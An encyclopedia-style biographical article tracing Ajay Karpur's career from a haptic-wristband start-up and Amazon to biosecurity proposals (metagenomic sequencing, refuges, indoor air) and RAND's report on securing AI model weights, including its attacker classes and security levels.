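# Ajay Karpur: career in engineering, biosecurity and AI security

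## Who is Ajay Karpur, and what did he do before biosecurity?

Ajay Karpur is an American electrical engineer who works on the security of artificial intelligence (AI). He is AI Program Officer at Longview, a philanthropic adviser, where he leads grantmaking on AI security. His best-known work is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report he wrote with five colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Before RAND, he worked in biosecurity, which means preventing, detecting and limiting outbreaks of dangerous pathogens, whether natural, accidental or deliberate.

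Karpur came to biosecurity and AI security from hardware. Longview's one-paragraph staff profile, *Ajay Karpur*, lists a job at Amazon and, before that, a hardware start-up with customers "from NASA to Fortune 500 companies". His own account of those years is only a few sentences in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Ajay Karpur on Metagenomic Sequencing* (a way of reading all the genetic material in a sample). He lists the jobs in order but gives no dates. Most of the dates come from the Arizona press and his university, which followed the start-up closely while it lasted.

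### Arizona State University

Karpur studied at Arizona State University (ASU) on a Flinn Scholarship, which pays for about 20 of Arizona's strongest high-school seniors each year to attend one of the state's public universities. He met both of his later co-founders through the scholarship. According to *Three Flinn Scholars launch startup Somatic Labs, release first wearable device* (Ellsworth, 2016), Karpur was in the scholarship's class of 2012, spent a year studying computer science in Singapore, and earned his degree in electrical engineering in May 2016.

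In the podcast, Karpur said that his student research began with medical devices, in "neural microsystems", and then moved to non-invasive human-computer interfaces. A neural microsystem is a device small enough to sit among nerve cells and pick up their electrical signals. A non-invasive interface passes information between a person and a machine without breaking the skin. Karpur did not say where he did the neural microsystems research, but ASU has a Neural Microsystems laboratory, and ASU News' *ASU engineer helps unlock mysteries of the brain* describes the lab as building microscale and nanoscale robotic devices that record the signals of neurons.

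Ellsworth's account is slightly different. It has Karpur researching electrophysiology (measuring the electrical activity of cells) and computational neuroscience in the same laboratory as his future co-founder Shantanu Bala, who worked on touch. This seems to confuse two laboratories. Bala's was the Center for Cognitive Ubiquitous Computing (CUbiC), where students built technology for people with disabilities, and electrophysiology would be an odd fit there.

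Karpur certainly worked at CUbiC as well. The centre's own record, *Ajay Karpur*, lists him as an undergraduate researcher and co-author of two papers. He is third of five authors on "Geo-social mobile health gaming" (2014) and sixth of nine on "A Multimodal Gamified Platform for Real-Time User Feedback in Sports Performance" (2016), which are normal positions for an undergraduate on somebody else's project. Going by their titles, both papers apply games to health or sport, and neither is about the touch technology he later sold.

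The people Karpur met at CUbiC may have been the more useful part of his time there. Many of the blind and visually impaired people the group worked with were ASU students, and he told ASU Now that he had "a lot of direct interaction" with those who would use the technology (*Creators of wearable tech for visually impaired win ASU Innovation Open*, 2017). ASU Now traced the start-up directly to that experience.

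### Somatic Labs

The original idea was Bala's. While in high school, he had begun researching haptic devices, which convey information through touch. By 2016 he had worked on a haptic glove, a suit that gave the wearer cues during physical therapy, and a way to turn the human voice into sensations on the skin. In 2014 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which came with $100,000 to continue the research, and he moved to Pittsburgh for a while to learn how to manufacture electronics. He then asked Karpur and Jake Rockland, a computer science student at the University of Arizona, to start a company with him.

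Sources differ on when the company began. LeVota (2017), in *Techstars Spotlight*, dates it to 2015, while Built In Colorado's *Somatic Labs* dates it to 2016. Ellsworth's chronology would explain both dates, because a first prototype appeared in December 2015 and Bala recruited his two friends during 2016. In August 2016, the three moved into a shared office at a business incubator in Phoenix.

Karpur was chief technology officer. Longview gives the title without naming the company, but Somatic Labs fits its description, including the NASA connection. It is less clear what Karpur personally built, since Bala, the chief executive, did most of the talking to reporters. Bala told ASU Now that the team had made its own plastics and circuit boards and written all its own software. Karpur was the electrical engineer of the three, and Rockland's experience was in firmware and apps, so the boards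 were probably Karpur's job, but that is a guess from their training.

### How Moment worked

The company's first product was Moment, a wristband with no screen. An ordinary watch or phone has a single vibrating motor, which can vary little besides the length and strength of its buzz. Moment had four, one at each corner of its underside. Each was a linear resonant actuator, in which an electromagnet pushes a small weight back and forth on a spring. Such an actuator vibrates most strongly for a given amount of power at the spring's natural frequency. The specification that Digital Trends printed includes "automated resonance tracking", meaning electronics that find that frequency and keep the actuator on it.

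With four points of contact the device could produce a sensation that seemed to move. Nothing actually travels across the skin. If one actuator fades out while its neighbour fades in, the wearer tends to feel a single touch sliding from the first corner to the second. WearLab's *Wearable Haptic Sleeve Interface for Spaceflight Robotic Arm Operations*, a description of an unrelated university project, calls this the tactile stroke illusion. Several strokes in a row, along the sides of the square or across its middle, make a shape. Bala compared the feeling to a finger "tracing out a triangle or an arrow" in The American Genius' *Moment might be the coolest wearable innovation so far*. (The fading is the standard way of producing the illusion. The company described the effect to reporters and left out the drive signals, so Moment's exact scheme may have differed.)

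Moment had no GPS receiver, so when a driver wearing it had to turn left, the phone worked out the position and route and sent the turn to the wristband over Bluetooth. The actuators then drew a stroke that moved left across the wrist and grew stronger when it was time to turn. Wearers hardly have to learn this signal, because it moves in the direction of the turn.

A caller's identity has no direction, so the patterns for callers had to be arbitrary. The app gave each contact a separate pattern, or the user chose one, and the wearer learned by repetition which pattern meant which person. Wareable's *Moment CEO on reimagining wearables with advanced tactile sensations* reported that the app could generate up to 1,000 patterns, enough for everybody in most people's address books. But Wareable gave no test of how many patterns a wearer could tell apart, and its reviewer had not tried the device,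 since only ten prototypes existed. The company claimed that the brain adjusts to the new stream of data through "sensory substitution", the use of one sense to take in what normally arrives through another, until reading it becomes intuitive. Sensory substitution is a real phenomenon, but without trials it is hard to judge whether four motors on a wrist were enough for a busy person to reach that point.

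Moment also had simpler uses. Musicians could feel a metronome's beat, and anyone could set a timer to pace work or exercise. Bala's first rough idea had been simpler still, a sensation that crept across the skin over an hour so that the wearer felt time passing. The wristband also had an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer, which together track motion and orientation. Outside developers could write apps for it for free. Karpur made a broad pitch for the device, telling Ellsworth, "Your entire body is one input device for an entire sense."

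### The prize, and a change of plan

The company began taking pre-orders for Moment in mid-September 2016. It aimed to sell $100,000 worth to pay for a first batch of 1,000 units, which it would make in Arizona and start shipping in March 2017. The price rose from the $129 listed in Wareable's *This haptic wearable gives you tactile alerts, alarms and navigation* to $199, and the shipping date slipped to 30 June, as Meddaugh reported in *Moment Wearable Shipping This Summer; Buoyed by $100,000 Prize*. By the beginning of April 2017 the company had 230 pre-orders, which even at $199 each would come to about $46,000, less than half the target.

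On 2 April 2017, Somatic Labs won the $100,000 first prize at the ASU Innovation Open, a new competition for student-led companies that drew 33 teams from several states. The electronics distributor Avnet funded the prize. Avnet's *Where are They Now* (2018) mentions a further $10,000 for Somatic Labs' part in a laboratory that Avnet ran on the campus. Bala told the judges that the team had one patent, though ASU Now did not name the inventor.

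In 2016 Bala had mostly presented Moment as a way for anybody to spend less time looking at screens. At the competition he said the company would start with people who have visual impairments, "because they needed this technology yesterday". One blind customer had described how he could only find out who was calling by having the phone announce it aloud, which is awkward in a meeting or a lecture. This was the better case for the product, because recognising a caller by touch gives a blind person some privacy that the phone did not otherwise offer, while it only saves a sighted person a glance.

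The company started shipping in June 2017 and had sold a little over 200 units by September. It already had roughly that many pre-orders in April, so the launch seems to have brought in few new buyers. By September the founders had also joined the Kansas City programme of Techstars, which introduces young companies to investors and business partners. Bala told LeVota there that Moment was a deliberate proof of concept, and that the company wanted to learn what people wanted from the technology before trying to increase sales. That may well have been sincere, but the company had hoped to build 1,000 units, so weak sales also gave it a reason to see Moment that way.

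Somatic Labs next offered Zorb, a platform that let other manufacturers add moving touch patterns to their own products, so that the company would no longer depend on selling its own wristband. Zorb included a software development kit, a firmware engine (firmware is the low-level software that runs on a device's own chips) and a design studio for creating the patterns. The company aimed it at mixed reality, which lays computer images over a view of the real world. The technology catalogue of EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, lists Zorb's markets as industrial, utility, military and space, whereas the company had aimed at general consumers in 2016 and blind students in 2017.

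The space part came from NASA iTech, a contest in which the agency invited companies from any industry to propose technology that might help its missions. Bala admitted in Tech.co's *Plasma, Haptics, and Germ-Fighting Robots Win NASA iTech Challenge Cycle 3* that the founders had been "a little bit unsure because we weren't an aerospace company". They applied anyway, with an entry that Tech.co's *Meet the Top 10 Finalists in NASA’s iTech Cycle 3 Challenge* lists as "Tactile interfaces for augmented reality to enhance communication". In early 2018 it became one of three winners out of ten finalists. According to ExecutiveBiz, the judges were NASA's chief technologists, potential investors and space industry leaders, and the entry offered a way to communicate in space without using the eyes or ears. The need for this is plausible, as the WearLab project began from a similar worry that people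 operating a spacecraft's robotic arm rely so heavily on visual displays that they can become overloaded.

The three winners received trophies, and ExecutiveBiz mentions no contract, so the contest alone did not make NASA a customer. But Longview lists NASA as a customer, and Karpur said in the podcast that the start-up had customers in the US federal government and the private sector. NASA presumably bought something before or after the contest, but what it bought and how much it paid are not public.

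The last dated news of the company is an April 2018 post by Avnet, which also mentions a regional win in a hardware competition. The company seems to have left Phoenix at some point, since Built In Colorado lists its headquarters in Denver. None of the founders appears to have explained publicly how or when it ended.

### Amazon

After the start-up, Karpur spent what he called "a few years" at Amazon, in two rather different parts of the company. One was Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power. He worked there on the machine learning platform. Such a platform gives customers tools to prepare data, train models and use the results, so they don't have to build and maintain those systems themselves. Karpur did not say which part of the platform he worked on.

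The other was Grand Challenge, Amazon's "moonshot" laboratory, which took on longer-term projects than ordinary product work. Karpur described his project there only as one in healthcare and life sciences. Longview calls it machine learning infrastructure for biotechnology, which suggests that he built the systems on which other people trained and ran their models. This work was far removed from circuit boards, but it brought him back to medicine, where his student research began.

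Neither account gives dates for Karpur's time at Amazon. Somatic Labs was still winning prizes in early 2018, so that year is a reasonable guess for the move, but he could have left before the company finished or stayed for some time after. Amazon was the last employer he named in the podcast before describing how the COVID-19 pandemic drew him into biosecurity.

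## How did an engineer come to biosecurity, and what did he argue there?

While quarantined in his apartment at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Karpur tried to work out how a new pathogen could spread so far with no early warning. He told Hear This Idea in June 2022 that he had assumed, "in my naivety", that diseases had a warning system like those for hurricanes. He read online and found that they did not.

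He then treated the matter as an engineering problem and asked what it would take to stop a dangerous pathogen that had just appeared in humans as fast as possible. The first step would be to detect it. That led him to pathogen-agnostic tests, which can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for, and from there to metagenomic sequencing. He considered building and deploying something straight away but concluded that he couldn't. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours put him in touch with people in the field, and those conversations eventually led to the work he was doing by 2022.

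### How metagenomic sequencing works

The usual laboratory test for an infection, PCR (polymerase chain reaction), looks only for a pathogen the laboratory already suspects. The laboratory adds primers, short pieces of DNA that stick only to matching parts of that pathogen's genome. An enzyme then repeatedly copies the stretch between the primers until there is enough DNA to detect. If the sample contains a different pathogen, the primers have nothing to stick to and the test comes back negative. Amplicon sequencing starts with the same copying step and then reads the sequence of the copies. This gives more detail, such as which variant a patient has, but only about whatever the primers matched.

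Metagenomic sequencing does not look for a specific target. The laboratory purifies the genetic material in a sample and reads millions of short fragments, which software compares with the genomes of known organisms. Fragments that match nothing, or match a known virus only loosely, may come from something new. Karpur compared the older tests, which do look for specific targets, to a man who searches for his lost keys under a lamp post because the light is there.

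Reading everything in a human sample turns up mostly human DNA, which makes the rest harder to see. A new sequence also isn't necessarily dangerous. Karpur said software could predict what unfamiliar sequences do and pick out the worrying ones, and he named the Secure DNA project from Kevin Esvelt's laboratory as an example. He went over this rather quickly, but the warning system he described depends on predicting from a virus's genome how well it will spread between people, which is much harder than seeing that it belongs to a dangerous family.

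### Three places to look

Karpur wanted sequencing in three settings. In clinics, a doctor would load a patient's saliva into a cartridge, put the cartridge into a box on the counter, and get a list of every pathogen in the sample within an hour. The box would also send the result, with the place and time, to public health authorities.

Clinics only see people who feel ill, so he also wanted regular "sentinel" testing of people likely to catch a new pathogen early. His examples were infectious disease researchers, airport security staff and workers at crowded livestock facilities.

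The third setting was the environment, which meant wastewater, waterways, and the air in stations and airports. He wasn't sure that sequencing was the best first tool there. Raman spectroscopy, which identifies substances by how they scatter light, might be able to check large volumes for something new that is growing, and sequencing could follow up. Janvi Ahuja, a computational biologist who co-hosted the interview, argued for monitoring all three settings at once, because wastewater covers a whole population but can miss a pathogen at low concentration, which a clinic might catch. Karpur agreed, and wanted to deploy whatever worked within a few years and add better versions later.

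### From $5,000 to $1

Scientists used metagenomic sequencing to identify the virus behind COVID-19, but Karpur remembered an estimate that it had been circulating for about 45 days by then. He blamed the delay on sequencing being a "tool of last resort". In *How an Early Warning Radar Could Prevent Future Pandemics*, the journalist Amos Zeeberg describes a 65-year-old man whom Wuhan Central Hospital admitted with fever and pneumonia on 18 December 2019. Doctors gave him antibiotics and influenza drugs, but six days later he was still sick and the head of the emergency department was puzzled.

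Delays like this matter because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, for example, an outbreak found 40 days sooner has had eight fewer doublings and is 1/256 of the size.

Karpur estimated the cost of goods for one metagenomic test at about $5,000, excluding the instrument. He wanted to cut that to about $1, with an instrument priced between $500 and a couple of thousand dollars, so that sequencing could compete with PCR. For a clinic that tests 100 patients a week, this would reduce the yearly cost of goods from about $26 million to about $5,200.

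The price also affects how early the warning comes. If one in every 100 people with a new disease gets a metagenomic test, on average about 100 people will have caught it by the time a test detects it. At $5,000 a test, doctors will save sequencing for patients whose illness nothing else can explain, so the share tested will be much lower than one in 100.

Another obstacle, besides money, was that in 2022 it took skilled staff to prepare a sample, sequence it and interpret the result. Karpur wanted a machine that somebody with little or no training could load in under a minute and leave unattended.

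### From the first patient to a response

The podcast's host, Fin Moorhouse, asked Karpur to imagine that a dangerous new pathogen had just appeared in 2050, when cheap sequencing was nearly everywhere. In Karpur's best case, the first patient walks into a clinic after being infectious for only a few hours. The sequencing machine finds something unfamiliar and potentially dangerous, and the doctor isolates the patient. If the threat passes a set threshold, the machine automatically notifies local, national and international authorities. Officials then use ring vaccination, tracing the patient's contacts and vaccinating both them and their contacts, to surround each case with immune people.

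A new pathogen would require a new vaccine. Karpur pointed out that Moderna had a candidate COVID-19 vaccine within days of getting the virus's genome. He also mentioned two programmes at DARPA, the US military's research agency, for quickly making vaccines, treatments and other medical products against biological threats, close to where people need them.

But a candidate vaccine must be tested and authorised before healthy contacts can receive it. Moderna's did not get emergency authorisation in the United States until December 2020, after large trials, and an outbreak can spread beyond the ring of contacts within weeks. So either regulators would have to accept a new vaccine largely on the record of earlier ones made the same way, or containment would have to rely mostly on isolation and contact tracing. A first patient is also very unlikely to see a doctor within hours, since many people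 with COVID-19 passed it on before they felt ill. Karpur proposed sentinel testing to address this. He also thought early detection would be worthwhile even if containment failed, because it would leave more time to develop countermeasures and get people to safety.

### Who should pay for it

Moorhouse asked why charities should pay to develop cheap sequencing if it would have so many buyers. Karpur replied that cancer medicine drives most of the sequencing industry, and that the industry assumes sequencing will be done in big central laboratories. Companies therefore improve their machines in a somewhat different direction from the one a small clinic needs.

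He also described a "valley of death" between the laboratory and the market. University researchers can follow an idea for years but get little help turning it into a product. The US government's small-business grants typically last a couple of years. Corporate laboratories, even the "moonshot" kind he had worked in at Amazon, want something to sell within a few years. DARPA allows more time, but it works for the military.

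His preferred alternative was the focused research organisation, an idea he credited to Adam Marblestone of the non-profit Convergent Research. Such an organisation has a chief executive and a small team, like a start-up, but it takes on a risky technical goal for a fixed period and has no shareholders expecting a product.

This was based on the idea of differential technology development, speeding up defensive technologies relative to dangerous ones so that defences arrive first. Karpur considered metagenomic sequencing a fundamental defensive technology. When Ahuja suggested that widespread sequencing would also discourage attackers by making them easier to catch, Karpur agreed and called this "deterrence by denial".

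Karpur said that philanthropy could not pay for sequencing everywhere, so private markets would have to cover much of the cost. He was "not certain" that such a system could be commercially viable, and cutting the cost and the waiting time was the best way he knew to make it viable.

Even a cheap test could sell badly unless governments or insurers bought it for the early warning it provides. A patient with a cough pays for a diagnosis, and for most coughs, knowing the exact virus doesn't change the treatment. The early warning mostly benefits people who didn't pay for the test.

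### The roadmap and the Open Philanthropy job

At the time of the interview, Karpur was working with others on a technology roadmap for sequencing. They were examining every step from sampling to data analysis to separate physical limits from regulatory and market ones. They had not yet settled on the main bottlenecks. He did not say who employed him or who had commissioned the work.

Convergent Research did publish a roadmap on the same question, *Towards ubiquitous metagenomic sequencing*, written "in collaboration with Open Philanthropy". Its target is a test that costs under $10, takes under an hour and is about as sensitive as PCR. The test would need to read 1 to 10 million fragments an hour. The fragments could be as short as 25 letters and the accuracy only a little above 95%, so the machine would not need to produce the long, near-perfect reads that other customers want. The two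 most promising methods were nanopore sequencing, which reads a DNA strand as it passes through a tiny hole, and optical sequencing of single molecules. The web page is now dated 4 September 2025, but an older Convergent Research blog index lists the roadmap under 4 September 2023, which is probably right.

This may well be what Karpur's roadmap became, but the connection is a guess because Convergent Research's announcement lists no authors. Karpur had mentioned nanopore and optical sequencing himself, and he worked at some point for Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

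Longview says he "previously worked on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving" but gives no title or dates. The profile seems to list his jobs from latest to earliest and puts this one between RAND and Amazon, so he probably held it after the pandemic began and before he joined RAND. He may already have been there in June 2022, since he talked about deploying philanthropic money much as a grantmaker would, though an outside collaborator could have said the same. Hear This Idea first described him in the podcast's notes as an engineer and entrepreneur "working on projects related to biosecurity" and later changed this to a job at RAND's Meselson Center, so the notes don't settle whether he was at Coefficient Giving then.

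Open Philanthropy was funding work on the questions that interested Karpur. It supported Convergent Research in June 2022 and later added $400,000 for biosurveillance, protective equipment and germicidal light. It also gave a researcher, Jake Pencharz, $12,900 to study the regulation and commercial prospects of metagenomic diagnostics, issues Karpur had doubts about. Neither grant notice mentions Karpur.

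Convergent Research also tried to set up the kind of organisation he had recommended. In a grant application, the physician Miti Saksena described its plan for a British organisation to develop bedside metagenomic tests, with a budget of £30 million to £50 million. The proposal was one of 12, out of more than 250, to win seed funding from a scheme that the British government ran with Schmidt Futures.

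### How the sequencing case has held up

Reading DNA has become much cheaper. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, reported paying less than $1,000 per billion read pairs (a pair is two reads from the same DNA fragment), an eighth of its estimate two years earlier. At that price, the 1 to 10 million reads in Convergent Research's target would cost roughly $1 to $10.

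The price comes from enormous machines, so it doesn't mean the problem is nearly solved. The Nucleic Acid Observatory planned its expansion, with $3 million from Open Philanthropy, around a sequencing system that reads about 25 billion pairs in one run. At 10 million pairs per patient, that is enough for 2,500 patients. A wastewater project can fill such a run, but a clinic that wants an answer within the hour has only one patient to test. The price also excludes sample preparation and staff. The fall in price has therefore helped much more in Karpur's environmental setting than in his clinical one. Grimm, in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* (2025), argues that it is now possible to collect enough data for an early-warning system that uses AI to analyse billions of reads a day. Imperial College London's *Preparing for the unknown* is more cautious and still counts cost as a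 barrier to deployment.

Hospitals have made more progress on speed. At a 2026 conference held by the sequencing company Oxford Nanopore, Adela Alcolea-Medina of the NHS Respiratory Metagenomics Network said her team could produce a report after 30 minutes of sequencing. The workflow covers bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites in one respiratory sample, according to Oxford Nanopore's *Pan-microbial pathogen detection in hours using metagenomic sequencing*. The whole process still takes hours because staff have to prepare the sample first. The company also has an interest in showing its product at its best. But the workflow is close to what Karpur wanted from a clinical test, and it already works on real patients.

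Metagenomic sequencing isn't yet a front-line test, though. In a medical journal, Rodino and colleagues (2024) described direct sequencing of patient samples as complex, expensive and largely a last resort, almost the same words Karpur had used two years earlier. In January 2026, a guest from the diagnostics company Delve Bio said on Let's Talk Micro's *Metagenomics in Clinical Microbiology* that it helps most in meningitis and encephalitis, in patients with weak immune systems, and when routine tests find nothing. The US Food and Drug Administration had not cleared any metagenomic diagnostics by 2025, according to rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*.

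Karpur described what should follow an alarm, from isolating the patient to ring vaccination, but he said little about how officials would decide whether to act on one. *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, addresses this gap. The center wants governments to build response protocols, a trained workforce and decision frameworks alongside the technology instead of after it comes online, or the new systems may only generate expensive data. If a country ran a million tests a day and only one in 100,000 raised a false alarm, officials would still get ten false alarms every day. Isolating ten patients is easy enough, but after a few months of this an official might be slow to react to a real alarm.

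### Refuges

For a pandemic that nobody could contain, Karpur wanted refuges. Two months before the interview, Zhang and Karpur (2022), in *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*, distinguished three purposes for them. A refuge could protect scientists while they develop countermeasures, keep alive a group of people who could rebuild after a collapse, or preserve certain values and ideas. The copy at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lists the working group as "Linch, Ajay, and a third, anonymous, collaborator", Linch being Linchuan Zhang. (The post as it now stands on the Effective Altruism Forum no longer names Karpur.)

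On the podcast he focused on the first purpose. The highest-security biological laboratories are designed to keep lethal pathogens in. Karpur would reverse that design and treat the outside world as the contaminated area. People would enter through airlocks and showers, spend time in quarantine, then put on protective suits and pass through a chemical shower to reach the interior. Air, water, food and supplies would all have to be decontaminated and then tested to confirm that the decontamination had worked. At the very least, the scientists inside would need equipment to synthesise DNA so they could make vaccines and treatments based on genetic material.

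The plan's weakness is that a refuge could protect the scientists without getting their work to anyone outside. A vaccine only helps if somebody can test it, manufacture it in bulk and deliver it, and Karpur was imagining a catastrophe in which supply chains might have failed.

Zhang and Karpur also needed a chief executive, and they wanted to expand their technical requirements from about ten pages to 40 before approaching an architecture firm. They then became advisers to an informal group on shelters, according to Tereza, an architect in the group. *Sheltering humanity against x-risk* reports that participants at a meeting on shelters that August broadly agreed that a single cause was unlikely to wipe out humanity, and that they saw a breakdown in society's ability to act as a major part of the danger. That view makes a building designed against one threat seem less useful, though Karpur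 had argued for several purpose-built refuges over one that could withstand everything. Interest in shelters has continued without him. In December 2024, a post that linked to Linch's post estimated that the materials for a shelter might cost as little as $10,000 a person.

### Clean air, and more engineers

Karpur also wanted a much more ordinary physical defence, indoor air standards that every new building would have to meet. Builders already accept the cost of fire safety, down to the fire retardants in the furniture, but he pointed out that there was "no such equivalent" for stopping the spread of disease. In existing buildings, owners could add fine filters to the ventilation, disinfect the air near the ceiling with ultraviolet light, seal leaks and rebalance the airflow. Schools would be one of the best places to start because diseases spread so easily there. The drawback he mentioned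 was that pushing air through a better filter takes more electricity.

This is probably the most practical of his proposals. A filter removes a new virus even if nobody has detected it, and no official has to act first. It also removes the ordinary viruses that keep children out of school every winter, so the buyer benefits even if no pandemic comes.

Funders have since shown particular interest in far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of roughly 200 to 240 nanometres, which may be safe to shine on people directly. In 2023, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Information* asked for evidence on its safety, effectiveness and adoption. Saksena reported that the team at Convergent Research had begun with more efficient lamps but came to think that good safety and efficacy trials would do more for the field. Justen (2025) was still setting out research priorities for far-UVC in *Advancing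 Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

All of this needs people who can build things, and Karpur thought the shortage of them was probably why he had been able to switch fields. He was not sure that others could follow his path, but he encouraged medical device, mechanical and civil engineers, physicists and materials scientists to get in touch. For ideas, he sent them to Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Ethan Alley's list, *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*. Snyder-Beattie and Alley thought that most of the projects could each cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by more than about 1%. Snyder-Beattie now runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund, which has given away more than $260 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. The team's 2025 advertisement for grantmakers, Open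 Philanthropy's *(Senior) Program Associate, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, said that many of the team's strong performers had no earlier background in biology or biosecurity.

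## What did he do at RAND, and what does he do now?

At RAND, Karpur worked with the Meselson Center, which covered biosecurity and AI. The show notes to Moorhouse and Righetti's *#49* (2022), the podcast interview about sequencing, list him as a senior research software engineer there. Another version of the notes leaves RAND out, so the episode's June 2022 date doesn't show when he took the job. He was working on AI security by 2023, when RAND published an interim version of *Securing AI Model Weights* with Karpur as third of five authors. The final version, from May 2024, lists RAND as his employer. By September 2026 he had moved to Longview.

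RAND (2024) described the Meselson Center as combining policy and technical research to reduce risks from biological threats and emerging technologies. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), for example, sets out a procedure the center developed for deciding when a research finding is too dangerous to publish. Karpur doesn't seem to have authored any of RAND's biosecurity publications. He may have worked on some without being an author, but his known work there is on AI.

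Longview places the AI security team he helped build in another unit, the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). The two units are closely related. Sella Nevo, who directed the Meselson Center when the weights report came out, now directs CAST, according to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026). RAND's *Staff* page lists a head of AI security and a head of biological risk, so CAST works on much the same subjects as the Meselson Center. Longview may be using the newer name for his team's eventual unit. It also says he advised "US government partners" on securing frontier AI, the most capable models of their time, but doesn't name the agencies.

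### The weights report

RAND released *Securing AI Model Weights* on 30 May 2024. Nevo was the lead author, followed by Dan Lahav, Karpur, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Alexander Bradley and Jeff Alstott. All of them worked at RAND except Lahav, who runs the security company Irregular, then called Pattern Labs.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues concentrated on weights because a thief who copies them avoids nearly all the cost of building a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and no developer would be watching for misuse. Weights are also easier to guard than some other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's basic design, but the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and most people who use the model never need to read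 the whole file.

The team interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies, government specialists and people who study insider threats. (The report's conclusion gives the number as 31, but its breakdown adds up to 32.) They then listed the attack vectors, the distinct ways an attacker could steal the weights. A vector generally needed evidence that someone had already used it successfully against a real system. The team also included a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence, and some newer ones that most of the experts who commented thought likely to work.

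VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* put the number in the interim report at about 40. The final list has 38, in nine categories. Four of the categories, with 15 vectors between them, are fairly ordinary hacking:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- stealing or misusing login details
- breaking the system that controls access
- getting around that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights

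Another five vectors are specific to AI, such as training an imitation of a model on its answers. Three use unusual ways to get at data or networks, such as picking up the signals that electronic equipment leaks. Seven need physical access, the most extreme being a military takeover of the site. Three more go through suppliers, and the last five work through people, such as by bribery or extortion. A company with excellent software defences could therefore still lose its weights through a bribed employee.

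### Five attackers and five levels

The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to work for each of five classes of attacker, which Nevo's team called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). The target was an average technology company with only basic protection. Each score describes a single operation, so it understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. For example, if one operation has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts works is about 64%. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

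The team then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. They generally placed a defence against a vector in the lowest level at which the matching attacker scored above 1. Eight of the vectors were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals could ignore them.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, uses the same definitions of the attackers below. Each level includes the protections of the levels before it.

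| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Level | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights only on servers, mandatory outside security reviews |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | SL3 | Restricted software for using the weights, an insider threat programme, two independent security layers |
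| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | Limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

If a disgruntled researcher at an AI company tried to sell its weights, that would be an OC3 attack, even though the researcher would have far less than $1 million to spend. Most SL2 protections would do little to stop it, because the researcher would already have a valid login and a reason to be on the servers. Nevo and colleagues left insiders out of the threats SL2 is meant to stop, and warned that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

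At SL3, the company first cuts the number of people who can use the weights. The rest use software that lets them run the model but makes the file hard to copy. Sensitive actions may need a second person's approval, and both staff and automated systems look for unusual activity. The researcher now needs an accomplice or a flaw in the software, and also has to avoid being noticed. The company adds a second, independent layer of security in case the first fails.

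An intelligence agency might already know of a flaw in that software that its makers haven't found, so SL4 moves the most important protections into hardware. One is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 10 kilobytes a second, a terabyte would take more than three years to get out, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

But 10 kilobytes is only about 2,000 words, and a popular chatbot sends its users far more than that every second, so the company would have to loosen the limit or apply it to each machine separately. The experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought it would fail to stop theft and would badly disrupt legitimate use. Both views could be right for different systems, since a model that only a few researchers use can tolerate a much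 lower limit than one that serves the public.

SL5 goes further and keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. In 2024, the team wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

The immediate recommendations were more modest. In its newsletter, RAND highlighted three: let fewer people use the weights, set up insider threat programmes, and hire outsiders to attack the company as a real adversary would. The report also advised companies to gather all copies of the weights into a few closely monitored systems. The experts overwhelmingly agreed on confidential computing as a next step. It keeps data encrypted in memory even while the processor is working on it, so that somebody who takes control of the machine still can't read the weights. The technology was not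 ready for production use in mid-2024.

### How reliable are the levels?

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed sharply about the two highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, in which case a company that builds SL4 would waste a lot of money and slow down its researchers for nothing. Others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case even eight layers of security would mostly just delay the attackers. The report's scores can't settle this because they are only a rough midpoint of expert opinion, and the experts also disagreed most about what the strongest attackers can do.

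Nevo's team defined SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. That is a weak assurance, because a single successful theft would give the attacker a copy that nobody can take back.

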